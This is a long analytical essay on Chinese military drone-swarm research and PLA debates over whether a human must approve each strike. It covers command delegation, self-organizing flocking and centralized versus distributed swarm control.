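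Some of the gaps are also reasons for caution about the Atlas coverage in March. It presented small, medium and large drones as already complementing one another, whereas CETC wrote in the September article that mixed swarms would "gradually become viable" after breakthroughs in algorithms, coordination and networking. Both can be true if "mixed" in the article mainly means combining aircraft with ground vehicles and boats. Otherwise, the coverage advertised a capability that CETC's own institute considers unfinished. Difficulty with small targets in clutter is another reason not to conclude much from a demonstration with three vehicles on a test range.

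None of the five capabilities concerns human control, so a swarm could score perfectly on all of them whether or not an officer approved its strikes. The achievements listed under planning and decision-making are formation changes, routes and the division of tasks. Target screening is treated as sensing and listed under situational awareness. This is a reasonable way for engineers to organize the work, but it leaves no obvious place to ask who decided that a detected object should be destroyed.

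### Whether combat units have swarms

As of April 2025, there was no public evidence that any Chinese swarm prototype was fully operational with line units, the ordinary brigades that would do the fighting. The 2021 landing exercise doesn't contradict this, because a brigade can try out equipment for a day without owning it or knowing how to maintain it. The magazine *Ordnance Technology* forecast that the 48-tube launcher would enter service shortly after October 2020, but more than four years later there was still no public sign that it was fully in use.

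The two big demonstrations of 2026 don't change this. The people in NUDT's footage were researchers, and technicians operated Atlas. In September, CETC was still describing a transition from "isolated experiments and small-scale demonstrations" to wide deployment and calling for realistic drills to speed up combat readiness. If its swarms were already in regular service with combat brigades, CETC would probably have said so.

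The best later evidence comes from an army exercise that Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, reported in August 2026 under a headline that called the drones a swarm. On a commander's order, several drones carrying breaching charges dived onto obstacles built by the opposing side. A group of smoke drones then blinded the enemy's observation posts and firing positions, and soldiers advanced. The commander was Wang Xiaoming, a political instructor in a combined arms brigade, the kind of line unit in question.

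This shows that at least one ordinary brigade uses groups of drones in an attack, with different drones doing different jobs in sequence. The drones may not have coordinated with one another, since a separate pilot could have flown each one, and the newspaper doesn't say how many drones or operators took part. It was also celebrating Wang, who had just received a national award, so it had little reason to report problems. The human role is clearer here than in the Atlas film, because the drones struck fixed obstacles after a commander gave the order. On this evidence the April 2025 finding still holds, although line units are now practicing with drones in ways that could prepare them to use a swarm.

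Chinese firms are also offering related weapons abroad. In December 2026, China News Service, a state news agency, described an export vehicle at the Zhuhai air show that carries dozens of light loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and destroy themselves when they strike a target. The vehicle can fire them in quick succession, like rockets. They then cruise at distances of ten-odd kilometers and, according to the promotional description, search for and attack enemy targets autonomously. That is a more direct claim about machines choosing targets than any in the reports on Atlas. But it is a sales claim about an export product and does not mention the munitions coordinating, so it is not evidence of a swarm or of what the PLA has in service.

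## What PLA authors say about who decides to strike

PLA authors disagree, sometimes within a single article, about whether a person should have to approve a strike. Coverage of the two big swarm tests of 2026 doesn't mention anyone approving one.

### Li Jiafu's rule and his forecast

In *China Military Science* in 2018, Li Jiafu sorted drone operations by whether a person is in, on or outside the loop. He wrote that with a human on the loop, a person must intervene for a kinetic strike, meaning one that does physical damage, unlike jamming or deception.

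This is stricter than the usual meaning of "on the loop." If "must" is meant literally, an attack could not go ahead merely because nobody stopped it. A swarm hunting for missile launchers would then search with a human on the loop but need a human in the loop to attack. The person would step in at certain moments, as in what some PLA authors call "command by intervention."

Li also forecast that autonomous swarms would become the "main mode" of future drone operations. This is hard to reconcile with his rule. An autonomous swarm is useful in large part because it can act faster than a person can direct it, but if someone has to step in for every strike, it can attack only as fast as that person decides.

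The two statements could both be true, because drones mostly scout, jam, relay messages and act as decoys rather than strike. Autonomous swarms could do nearly all of this work, and so become the main mode of drone operations, while people still approved every attack.

A less reassuring reading is that Li's rule applies only when a human is on the loop. When humans are outside the loop, by definition nobody can intervene. If future swarms mostly operate this way, the rule will cover fewer and fewer strikes, even if nobody repeals it.

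The first reading makes Li more consistent, but the second follows more directly from his categories. Either way, his rule is one author's position, not a PLA regulation, and it is separate from the definition of an autonomous weapon that China's diplomats use at the United Nations.

### Three steps and three kinds of swarm

In 2023, Hua Ji described a three-step progression from combat operated by people to machines fighting autonomously. An army could use all of Li's categories on the same day, with a pilot flying one drone while a swarm searches the next valley alone. Hua Ji's steps, by contrast, come in order, so an army that keeps people at the controls can look as if it hasn't reached the last one yet.

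Even the last step doesn't necessarily mean that machines choose the targets, because the term "autonomous combat" only describes how they fight. Drones that fly, coordinate and attack without help could still be attacking six launchers from a list that an officer approved the night before.

In 2019, Zhang Yuantao and co-authors distinguished between "goose flock," "bee swarm" and "mothership" warfare. In the bee swarm, planners fix the targets before launch. The drones may have a good deal of freedom in how they reach those targets, but if they recognize them correctly, they will strike only what the planners chose.

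The other two names describe formations that allow a person to choose targets later, though neither formation determines who chooses. In the geese formation, drones follow a leader, and the target can be chosen minutes before the attack, once the leader has reached the area. A pilot flying the lead aircraft can make that choice, but if the leader is another drone, its software or someone in contact by radio has to make it. A mothership carries smaller drones toward the fight. Planners could choose the targets before it leaves, or its crew or a distant headquarters could wait until the first scouts report back.

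In an article on the combat advantages of swarm intelligence carried by Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the *Global Times*, Zhang Yan and Wang Le sort swarms by how much collective intelligence they have. Their lowest type is the "pseudo-swarm," in which people on the ground fly several drones separately and the drones exchange no information. Each pilot can choose a target. They rank the centralized swarm above it, in which a ground command center serves as the brain and the drones don't interact with one another.

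When a command center on the ground directs a drone swarm, software may still make the decisions. Zhang and Wang give the example of an American flight of Avenger drones in November 2020, which lasted about two hours. Software on the ground directed the drones, and according to Zhang and Wang, the project used software to determine the best combat plan. An officer sitting next to a computer on the ground does have a better chance of interrupting it than if the computer were on a drone.

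Zhang and Wang call the simulation of eight drones attacking an American destroyer a pseudo-swarm, saying the drones benefited only from their numbers. Other Chinese authors cite the same simulation as proof of what swarms can do. Zhang and Wang date it to 2016, four years after the student project it resembles, so the figure of 2.8 drones getting through may come from a later study.

### The plan for a sea crossing and landing

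In 2020 Hu Hang and co-authors at NUDT published a plan in the university's journal, *National Defense Technology*, for using drone swarms to cross a sea and seize an island. They called a contested landing the most complex kind of joint operation and expected swarms to play a "pivotal role" in it.

According to CNA, the PLA authors divided the operation into the crossing, the landing and what follows. During the crossing, the swarms watch the enemy and the sea around the fleet, and deliver medicine, food and special equipment. They have no one to attack until the landing, when their strike roles begin. The first two columns of the table follow CNA's summary, and the third is an inference from the kind of target.

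| Phase | What the swarm does | When someone could choose the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | Removes fortifications, strikes hidden strongholds and helps hold the beachhead | Before launch for known fortifications, but only after discovery for hidden strongholds |
| After landing | Clears obstacles behind enemy lines | Before launch, if scouts have mapped the obstacles |
| After landing | Forms up at the front for the most dangerous offensive missions | Mostly during the fighting |
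| After landing | Gives close air support and covers crewed aircraft | Mostly during the fighting, as threats appear |
| After landing | Gives target instructions to long-range weapons, which then fire | After the swarm finds something |

CNA's summary doesn't mention anyone approving any of these strikes. It gives each role only a line or two, so this is weak evidence about the plan itself, which may cover approval elsewhere. According to the summary, the swarm reports small changes in the enemy's situation to a command post during the landing, to support the post's decisions. Officers there evidently still make decisions, some of which could be about what the swarm hits.

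The hidden strongholds are the most revealing item because their positions aren't known in advance, so nobody can put them on a target list. A bee swarm in Zhang Yuantao's sense, with its targets fixed beforehand, couldn't attack them unless someone updated its targets in flight. Either a person or the swarm has to decide that a bump in a hillside is a bunker and not a farmer's store, and then decide to attack it. Under Li's rule for a human on the loop, the strike would have to wait for a person's decision, but a swarm with permission to attack a class of targets could strike based on its own identification.

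Obstacles are easier to target because they don't move, so an officer can mark a tank trap on a photograph in the morning and send the drones in the afternoon. The role at the front is the hardest of the three, because soldiers on both sides are moving and some of the people near the swarm are infantry from its own side. The short list of roles therefore covers tasks that could need quite different amounts of human control, and a single rule for all of them would be odd.

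Other plans in CNA's survey include a command post. Yue Lijun, Wang Fan and Zhao Chaoxian proposed in 2022 that uncrewed aircraft and vessels send their images and other intelligence to a command ship, which would combine them into a single view of the situation. In 2023, authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wanted drones around Taiwan to report promptly to the command ship so that the formation's command post could make timely decisions. As CNA describes them, both plans get information to people, but neither requires the drones to wait for an answer.

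A plan from June 2024 puts more strain on commanders. Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, and colleagues simulated using only uncrewed platforms to blockade an island shaped roughly like Taiwan. The defenders had many air-defense missile launchers on the island and ships and submarines around it. Chen and colleagues argued that crewed forces would be a poor use of money against such targets because they were scattered, well hidden and mobile.

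Their force had large drones for reconnaissance and others for strikes. Smaller drones filled the gaps at low altitude and took a closer look at possible targets when the data needed confirming. Because that closer look gives a better picture before an attack, it is a natural point for a person to check the software's work. Other software could equally do the checking, and it is unclear from CNA's summary which was intended.

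The force also included cruise missiles that detect and destroy sources of radio emissions. By design, these missiles work on something like permission to attack a class of targets, rather than approval for each one. Officers could therefore be in charge of an "uncrewed" blockade throughout, and it could still destroy things that none of them had seen.

### Autonomy for non-lethal tasks

In 2025 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, reported that its Chinese sources stressed autonomy for non-lethal tasks. None of the swarm research it found described autonomous kinetic strikes. These findings are the best support for the reassuring reading of Li, in which swarms become autonomous in most tasks but a person still decides whether to strike.

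The institute cautioned that classified work might look different. This is a serious caveat because a military would have particular reason to keep this subject out of open journals. A researcher can publish on how drones divide up a search without revealing much about how the PLA intends to fight. A paper on letting drones kill without human approval would interest foreign intelligence services more and be more embarrassing to Chinese diplomats.

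A swarm limited to non-lethal tasks can still determine who is killed. In the landing plan, one of the swarm's jobs is to give target instructions to long-range weapons. The drones doing this carry no explosives and hit nothing, so the job could be classed as reconnaissance. But if a missile crew fires at whatever coordinates it receives, the drones have selected the target.

Most of the steps that lead to a strike, such as searching an area or labeling a truck, are harmless on their own. Engineers could develop autonomous search, detection, classification and task-sharing in separate papers and leave a later team to connect classification to the weapon. The institute found that the open research it examined did not describe this connection, and I don't think the finding supports much more than that.

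<br>

### How much of command to hand over

Some PLA authors argue for less human intervention, though usually when writing about command in general and not about swarms. Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Sciences predicted a growing role for AI in tactical command. According to Iida, they also argued that intelligent command systems should receive command authority in air defense, missile defense and network defense, to avoid failures caused by slow human reactions.

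The argument is strongest in these cases. If a missile is 40 seconds away, an officer who takes a minute to think will respond too late. The target is also usually a machine on its way to attack, so a mistake is less likely to kill a bystander, although an airliner can look like a threat on radar. Both reasons are weaker for a swarm looking for launchers in the hills, because it can often wait and there are people on the ground.

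Besides politically sensitive operations, Yuan and his co-authors allowed two other exceptions at the tactical level, wanting people in direct command when an operation has special objectives or takes place in a complex environment. Read broadly, the last exception could undo much of the rule. Hu Hang and co-authors wrote that a contested landing is the most complex joint operation there is. If so, it would seem to qualify, and so would most of the fighting for which the PLA wants swarms. How much the exception covers depends on who decides that an environment is complex, and whether they decide before the swarm takes off.

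Yuan and his co-authors would give AI less authority above the tactical level. In campaigns, which are larger operations made up of individual battles, AI could take over some of the authority for planning, assigning duties, allocating resources and selecting targets. In strategy, people would keep firm control over when to start and stop fighting and over weapons that can cause mass casualties, and AI would only assist them.

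Across these levels, people keep control of the war while machines increasingly control individual strikes. This is almost the reverse of what someone worried about individual deaths might want. One defense is that a mistaken decision to start a war does kill far more people than a mistaken strike. But under this arrangement, Yuan and his co-authors can sincerely say that humans retain final authority even though software decides whether to strike the crane truck.

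Their scheme also places target selection at two levels. Suppose AI helps draw up the campaign's target list, an officer approves 300 entries in an afternoon, and a swarm then attacks the ones it can find. The officer has formally chosen every target, but may have done little more than accept a list that software wrote.

Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University went further still in the 2019 article that Iida summarizes. He expected people and machines to share decisions at first, with people supplying creativity and machines supplying speed and precision. He thought AI might make strategic decisions with no human involvement if neural networks advanced far enough. Yuan and his co-authors would reserve strategic decisions for people, however quickly AI improved. Li Minghai's forecast depends on technology that he didn't claim existed, so it is better evidence of what a PLA scholar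 could publish in 2019 than of what the PLA was building.

Dong Jianmin, in *China National Defense Daily*, made much the same complaint as Yuan and his co-authors, that the human brain can't absorb so much fast-changing information and that commanders working alone will decide too late to matter. But he would still leave the decision to commanders, with a system that analyzes the battlefield and prompts them to make it. Such prompts would hurry them, and if one came with a recommended answer and only ten seconds to respond, the commander may have little left to decide.

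Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces defended the human role on more philosophical grounds. He argued that people can act on their own initiative and will remain the decisive factor in war, and that deep learning and smart chips are products of human wisdom. I find this argument less helpful than it sounds, because someone could accept all of it and still let a swarm choose its targets. The people who built the software and launched the drones would have taken the initiative, and the machines would be carrying out their wishes.

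An April 2023 *PLA Daily* article says that drones that fly and fight alongside crewed platforms should keep formation and avoid threats automatically, and carry out the crewed platform's orders "relatively autonomously." It describes their present autonomy as low and complete reliance on the crew's control as a problem in a fast, confusing fight. It therefore takes a middle position that favors more autonomy for drones in carrying out orders given by people. How much the drone decides depends on the order. An order to destroy a launcher at a given position leaves it very little choice, while an order to deal with the air defenses in a valley leaves it most of the choice.

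Some authors have other worries about automation. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen of NUDT counts "algorithmization" among the advantages of swarms, meaning the use of algorithms and microprocessors to process large amounts of information. According to CNA's summary, he warns that an opponent might decipher the algorithms, and he recommends better encryption. That is a sensible military concern, but encryption would not stop an algorithm from mistaking a crane for a launcher.

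Articles from the last few years haven't settled who decides to strike. In a September 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper, Chai Shan called the future form of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which translated the article, said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy," so it is good evidence that the PLA's official outlets favor the general move toward intelligentized warfare. But air warfare could be intelligentized whether or not an officer approves every strike.

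*Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), written for Chinese naval personnel, discusses Xi Jinping's call to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces." That phrase contains no guidance on what these forces may do without human approval.

The most recent article to deal with both swarms and the human role appeared in *PLA Daily* on March 17, 2026. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarizes its argument that cheap drones could win through sheer numbers. The article relies on Lanchester's square law, an early twentieth-century formula in which a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Under this law, doubling the number of drones makes up for a fourfold gap in quality. A hundred drones, each four times as good as an ordinary one, would have a strength of 4 × 100², or 40,000, the same as two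 hundred ordinary drones (200²).

According to McCauley, the article also says that drones don't suffer fatigue or mental stress, but that people remain critical for strategic judgment, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. McCauley says many PLA articles on intelligent warfare share this commitment to a human role. None of the three tasks the article gives people is approving a strike, so an officer could do all of them while the swarm picked its own targets.

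The square law's assumptions are also hard to meet under close human control. The law assumes that every unit can keep attacking and can turn to a new target as soon as the old one is gone. Suppose an officer has to approve each strike and takes five seconds to do so. That allows 12 strikes a minute, whether the swarm has 50 drones or 200. Under the square law, the larger swarm is 16 times as strong, but it strikes no faster than the smaller one as long as the officer is the bottleneck. To benefit fully from the larger swarm, the PLA would have to add officers or give wider permissions, and permission to strike a whole class of targets would require fewer staff.

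McCauley sees the same tension but suggests that relying on human control could lessen the impact of autonomous systems. Numbers alone may not deliver the promised victory anyway. In the blockade simulation by Chen Huijie and colleagues, adding more drones or better ones "did not necessarily yield better results" once the force was large and varied enough. If that holds outside the simulation, the PLA would gain little from enlarging a swarm beyond a certain size, and would have less reason to give up human approval of strikes.

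## Self-organizing swarms and the military chain of command

Requiring an officer to approve every strike slows a swarm down because every decision has to pass through one person. Some swarms avoid a similar bottleneck in flight because neither a person nor a lead drone directs their movements. Each drone follows a few rules about the drones near it, and together they form an orderly group. Engineers call this order emergent because it appears in the group although no single rule describes it. Of the various ways to control a swarm, this method fits worst with an army in which an officer has to answer for whatever happens.

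### How a flock turns

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, an American computer graphics researcher, published a model of flocking with three rules that swarm engineers still build on. Each simulated bird keeps apart from its neighbors, matches their direction and speed, and steers toward the middle of the group around it.

Suppose five drones, A to E, are flying north side by side. A, at the western end, detects a hill and swerves 40 degrees to the right. After that, each of the five drones repeatedly sets its heading to the average of its own and its immediate neighbors' headings. The table shows the drones' headings under this rule alone, in degrees to the right of north.

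| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Eventually | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The other two rules add to the turn. A's swerve brings it closer to B, so B moves right to keep its distance, and E drifts after the others to stay with the group. All five drones have turned, though none sent an order. No drone started with their final heading, and the turn may be too small to miss the hill.

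If C, in the middle, had swerved instead, the group would have settled at about 9 degrees, because C has two neighbors to influence and A has only one. The same swerve under the same rules therefore leads to different courses, depending on which drone detects the hill first. Anyone can work this out on paper for five drones in a fixed line, but engineers usually have to simulate it for 200 drones whose neighbors keep changing.

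None of the three rules covers target selection, so a swarm could flock this way and still strike only targets an officer had listed.

### Pigeons and wolves

Chinese military funding for self-organizing swarms goes back at least to 2016. According to China Brief, research guidelines from the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, included self-organizing networks for "bee swarm" drones. CETC said the 67 drones it flew that year used a "centerless" network. An accompanying animation showed a swarm hunting down a missile launcher and diving onto it, but the animation is not evidence that the drones could do this.

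Much of the research borrows from animal behavior. The best-known example comes from Beihang University in Beijing, which has close ties to military aviation. In 2014, Duan Haibin of Beihang and Qiao Peixin introduced pigeon-inspired optimization, a method for planning the paths of flying robots. It is based on an account of how pigeons find their way home, using the sun and the Earth's magnetic field when far away and landmarks when close.

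Each "pigeon" is a possible route, with a score for how short and safe it is. In the first stage, all the routes shift toward the best one found so far, with some randomness so that the search doesn't settle on it too early. In the second stage, the program discards the worse half in each round and moves the remaining routes toward the middle of the good ones.

The pigeons in this method do not represent drones. One computer could run the whole method before takeoff for a single aircraft, and an officer could inspect the route it produced. In a 2017 paper, however, Duan and Luo Qinan did treat each drone as a bird. They based a method of flock control on the hierarchy in pigeon flocks, where some birds consistently follow others.

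The work on wolves has the same ambiguity. Wu Husheng and Zhang Fengming of the Air Force Engineering University published a "wolf pack algorithm" in 2014. In it, scouts search, a lead wolf calls the others toward the best find, and the pack closes in. The "prey" is the best solution to a mathematical problem. In 2019 Duan and colleagues applied wolf behavior to assigning drones to targets. This is closer to combat, but someone or something has already selected the targets before assignment starts. Beihang researchers have also modeled hawks for simulated fights between swarms.

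An animal name is therefore weak evidence that a swarm organizes itself, and weaker evidence that it picks its own targets.

### Answering for a result that nobody ordered

The commander of a PLA unit makes important decisions under the oversight of the unit's Communist Party committee and shares responsibility for them with a political commissar, the officer in charge of the Party's work in the unit. When a strike goes wrong, superiors can search this chain for whoever ordered or allowed it.

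PLA writers increasingly stress that a human commander must keep final authority over operations that use AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for statements of this principle and found them in 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025. But the number of articles about AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so much of the increase may reflect the newspaper's growing interest in the subject. Lim treats the count as evidence of the institution's public commitment, not of what officers privately believe.

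This commitment is harder to keep if a swarm self-organizes to select targets as well as to fly. Suppose a swarm attacks any object that three drones have reported as a launcher. A drone normally reports an object that it scores at 60 percent or higher, but the threshold drops to 50 percent if a neighbor has already reported it. One drone scores the crane truck in the hills at 70 percent and reports it. Two others score it at 55 percent and report it only because the first drone did. The swarm then attacks the truck, although no person ordered the strike and no single drone selected the target.

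A commander could reply that armies already accept some unpredictability. An artillery officer knows how widely shells will scatter but not where each will land, and simulations could give similar figures for a swarm. This argument is reasonable for searching or flying in formation, where it hardly matters which drone goes where, but it is less convincing for strikes. Shells scatter around a point the officer chose, whereas a swarm could mistakenly attack something the officer never considered.

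### Setting the task and stepping in

Some PLA authors propose "command by intervention," in which people set the swarm's task, watch its progress and step in when needed. This puts the human on the loop, so the commander doesn't have to direct every drone. It works only if the commander notices a problem in time and can change what the swarm does.

The second condition is complicated by the time a swarm takes to follow a change made to one drone. Suppose an operator can steer only drone A and holds it at 40 degrees to the right. The others will follow eventually, but E, at the far end, needs more than 50 rounds of averaging to come within 4 degrees of that heading. At ten rounds a second, this takes about five seconds, which may be too long to call off an attack. An order to stop would have to reach every drone directly and override the flocking rules.

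Intervening too often also does harm. Writing in *PLA Daily* in June 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao warned commanders against getting caught up in details and suppressing their subordinates' initiative. They recommended adjusting the degree of control to the mission, the complexity of the battlefield and the subordinates' ability. They were writing about human subordinates, but the advice would suit a swarm too. For example, a swarm that is good at spacing itself but bad at recognizing cranes should be free to manage its own spacing and be closely supervised when it identifies cranes.

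Chen Yugong's 2020 article in *China Military Science* deals with autonomous cooperation, in which units coordinate directly with each other instead of waiting for a superior to do it. This takes a person out of the coordination, but a person may still choose the target.

Some delegation is clearly necessary. If 200 drones each report their position ten times a second, no staff could read the 2,000 reports arriving every second, so Senior Colonel Wu Minwen has good reason to want algorithms to process the information. His warning that an enemy may decipher those algorithms is especially relevant to flocking. Encryption protects the drones' messages, but an enemy might infer the rules by watching how the drones move, then use a decoy to pull the group off course, much as A's swerve did. Regular behavior that helps a commander predict the swarm may also help the enemy predict it.

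### Orders that a machine can read

Another proposal is to rewrite orders so that software can use them. The PLA has updated more than 80 percent of its official military dictionary in the first revision since 2011. UA.News' *Chiny zaktualizowały ponad 80% słownika wojskowego*, a Polish-language summary of a South China Morning Post report, adds that *PLA Daily* has called for the terms for intelligentized warfare to be refined until machines can use them. Standard terms are only a first step, since software must also recognize the objects they name, such as a launcher in a camera image.

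A captain can act on the order "Deal with the air defenses in the valley," but for a swarm someone has to turn it into settings, such as the boundaries of the valley, the classes of object that count as air defenses, the number of strikes allowed, and what to do if the radio link fails. Recording these settings could improve accountability, because investigators could later see exactly what the commander had permitted.

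It could also move part of the decision to the person who translates the order into settings. If the captain says "air defenses" and a technician's settings include any large truck with a raised arm, the technician has widened the order, perhaps without either of them noticing. A human subordinate who found a crane truck in the valley could ask whether the captain meant to include it.

### The dispute over delegation in *PLA Daily*

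The main argument for delegating more is speed. PLA Daily (2021) listed how long the cycle from observing to acting had taken in recent wars: about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike a target made the cycle almost immediate. But people piloted many of those drones remotely, and much of the time saved came from letting whoever found the target attack it, which doesn't require software to choose the target.

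Starting on July 30, 2026, *PLA Daily* ran at least four articles on giving frontline commanders more freedom. The first article recommended mission command, the Western practice of giving subordinates an objective and letting them choose the method, on the grounds that scattered units without real-time orders have to decide for themselves. The South China Morning Post and DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) brought the debate to foreign readers in November.

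On October 18, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to ask for approval "level by level" before striking. They proposed that a frontline unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. They also argued that large, fixed command posts are easy to find and destroy, and that a unit that already has authority can keep fighting without one. But they would keep campaigns and strategy under central control, and they made centralized, unified command a precondition for the scheme.

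On November 2, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute wrote about Delta, Ukraine's system for sharing battlefield data. They say troops who were given authority beforehand can strike a target inside their assigned area without asking again. Permission for an area is the widest kind, but here a soldier selects the target rather than an algorithm. Their article appeared on the newspaper's page about foreign militaries, so it is weaker evidence of a plan for the PLA than the October article.

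Three days later, another *PLA Daily* article was more cautious. It argued that intelligent technology has embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the chain of command rather than removing it. If so, a shorter chain would have fewer places where errors could go unnoticed, but it would also have fewer people to catch them.

In June 2026, Li Feng described in *PLA Daily* how an air force regiment had delegated some decisions to sergeants. Its leaders found that the chain of command was too long, so they put sergeants in charge of "modules," small groups with their own tasks. Battalion and company commanders now give only the core task, and the sergeants can decide how to ready their troops, move, camouflage a position and pack up equipment. One sergeant leads a missile-launch module, but Li doesn't list firing among the decisions sergeants can make.

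### Whether the Party will let go

American analysts doubt that this freedom will go far. In *Peace Disease*, a study of PLA weaknesses, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) argue that sharing command between a commander and a commissar could slow responses and limit initiative in wartime. They also expect the PLA to have serious trouble with unplanned targets, where a searching swarm would be most useful. Their evidence includes interviews with military personnel from the United States and five other places who have dealt directly with the PLA. However, they set out to look for weaknesses, and peacetime encounters may not reveal what the Party would permit in a war.

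A Chinese exercise provides similar evidence. According to a Ukrainian-language summary by UA.News, PLA forces twice scored simulated hits on their own air force's planes. The PLA responded in part with a higher-level training program that distributes resources centrally. That is a sensible way to stop the services from shooting at each other, but it gives junior officers little practice in coordinating on their own.

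The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* offers some contrary evidence, reporting that the PLA considers it critical for frontline commanders to plan for themselves from higher-level objectives and not just follow orders. Trusting officers to do this is harder, however. Lim notes that five of the six members Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone by January 2026. Seeing this may make officers more inclined to ask permission than to act on their own judgment.

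In a 2025 PLA report described in Gertz's *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare (I)*, Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng expect unmanned warfare to become a primary mode of combat and want the Party to keep control over operations. In the second part of Gertz's column, the American analyst Joshua Arostegui suggests that US and allied forces willing to delegate more to forward systems "may possess a decisive speed advantage" over PLA units slowed by political oversight and ethical reviews.

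Arostegui's argument is strongest if the oversight takes place strike by strike. A Party committee could instead approve an area and a class of targets the day before, which would let the Party keep formal control without the commissar slowing the swarm during the attack.

Distrust of officers could even make machines more attractive. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarizes work by three Georgetown University researchers, who write that China's leaders don't trust their chain of command and want AI to help compensate for the PLA's limited combat experience. The procurement documents also include drone swarms that could identify and track targets and coordinate attacks independently. The documents record what the PLA wants, not what it has, but they are a reason not to assume that the Party will be as reluctant to trust software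 as it is to trust its officers.

### A junior officer and a machine

Giving a swarm permission to destroy launchers in a valley resembles giving a lieutenant the same permission in several ways. In both cases, the commander sets limits beforehand, doesn't see the particular target and may learn of the strike only afterwards. Both the swarm and the lieutenant can keep going when the radio fails, and both can mistake a crane for a launcher.

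With the lieutenant, though, a person still selects the target, and that person can notice that the order no longer makes sense, refuse it, or explain the mistake to an investigator. Officers and software are also trained differently. When Qin Jinchuan, one of the regiment's new module leaders, submitted his first movement plan, his superiors rejected it because he had considered how to operate the equipment but not concealment, emergencies or ammunition. He then studied with the battalion and company commanders. Engineers can correct software after an error, but the software has no general idea of what its commander would want in a case nobody foresaw.

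Copies of the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten lieutenants each see a crane truck, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking it for a launcher. On average, one of them will be wrong, and it is almost impossible that all ten will be. If ten swarms use software that can't recognize a folded crane boom, all ten may attack. The software would still have an advantage if its error rate were much lower, or if the lieutenants were exhausted and frightened.

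Shi and Zhao's proposal to widen authority under sudden threat would work differently for a lieutenant than for a swarm. A lieutenant has to judge that the threat is real and may later have to defend that judgment. In a swarm, the trigger might be a setting, such as the loss of three drones within a minute, that expands the permitted targets from six listed launchers to any air-defense vehicle. An enemy could trigger the expansion by shooting down three drones, and bad weather could also trigger it if it brought down three drones that quickly.

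## Centralized, leader-follower and distributed control

A swarm's permissions can widen after three losses only if a computer counts the losses. The swarm's control architecture, the pattern of who sends information and orders to whom, determines whether the counting happens in a command vehicle, in a lead drone or in every drone.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, set out four such patterns in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), ordered from most to least centralized. Analysts have since used them to sort Chinese research.

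### Four patterns

Under centralized control, every drone reports to one planner, which assigns each drone's task. Scharre notes that this takes high bandwidth. Images take more data than position reports. If 200 drones each sent video at two megabits a second, the planner's station would have to receive 400 megabits a second by radio from moving aircraft. If the station fails, no drone gets a new task, and the drones' next actions depend on how engineers programmed them.

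Centralized control is the easiest pattern to supervise because one station receives all the reports and assigns all the tasks. An officer there can stop an attack before the order goes out.

Hierarchical control puts lead drones between the station and the rest of the swarm. Suppose the 200 drones form ten squads of 20, each with one leader. There are still 200 links, but only ten run to the station, and the other 190 run within squads and can be short. Losing a leader cuts off the other 19 drones in its squad unless one of them takes over, but the other nine squads can continue.

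An officer can stop a squad through its leader drone, but sees only what the leader forwards. If the leader sends the words "launcher found" without the picture, nobody at the station can tell if the object is actually a crane truck.

Drones that coordinate by consensus exchange messages until they agree on an answer, for example by voting or through an auction. A swarm of 200 drones has 19,900 possible pairs, so designers often have each drone exchange messages with only a few others, and the information spreads over several rounds. Scharre suggests this pattern for drones with only low-bandwidth links. Losing one drone rarely matters much, unless it was the only link between two parts of the swarm. A person can connect to any drone and read the answer the group has reached, but an order to stop may also have to spread from drone to drone.

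The least centralized pattern is emergent coordination, in which each drone only reacts to its neighbors, as in flocking. *Recent development of unmanned aerial vehicle swarms* (Jia, Tian and Li, 2020) traces the idea of swarm warfare to animals that decide how to move from local sensing and simple communication rules. Emergent coordination can work without radio messages. A drone can watch its neighbor turn, or respond to a change that another drone has made to the surroundings, much as termites build in response to what other termites have already built.

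A distributed swarm has no central controller, so an enemy can't cripple or hijack all of it at once. For the same reason, the swarm's own commander has no single place from which to see what it is doing or stop it. Engineers could give every drone a receiver for a stop order, but that would add a central channel to a swarm that otherwise works without one.

A person can still control a swarm before launch by choosing the rules each drone follows. *Designing for Doctrine*, from Air University, the US Air Force's center for military education, argues that controlling each drone's steering behaviors makes it possible to control the flock's. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli are more doubtful, and find no general method that explains how individual rules produce a desired group behavior. Air University's argument is about navigation and keeping drones apart, where engineers understand the rules fairly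 well. It gives less reason for confidence about a swarm whose drones also react to one another's target reports.

Scharre compares decentralized swarms to the Allied paratroopers scattered over Normandy on D-Day. The scattering wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but it also made the small groups very hard for the Germans to counter. He gives an example of an order simple enough for these conditions: "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you." Soldiers can remember it easily and follow it without a radio. But it also permits attacks on a class of targets that, read literally, includes civilians. A paratrooper would probably know that the order didn't mean civilians, but a drone would need a rule that excluded them.

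### How drones agree on a heading

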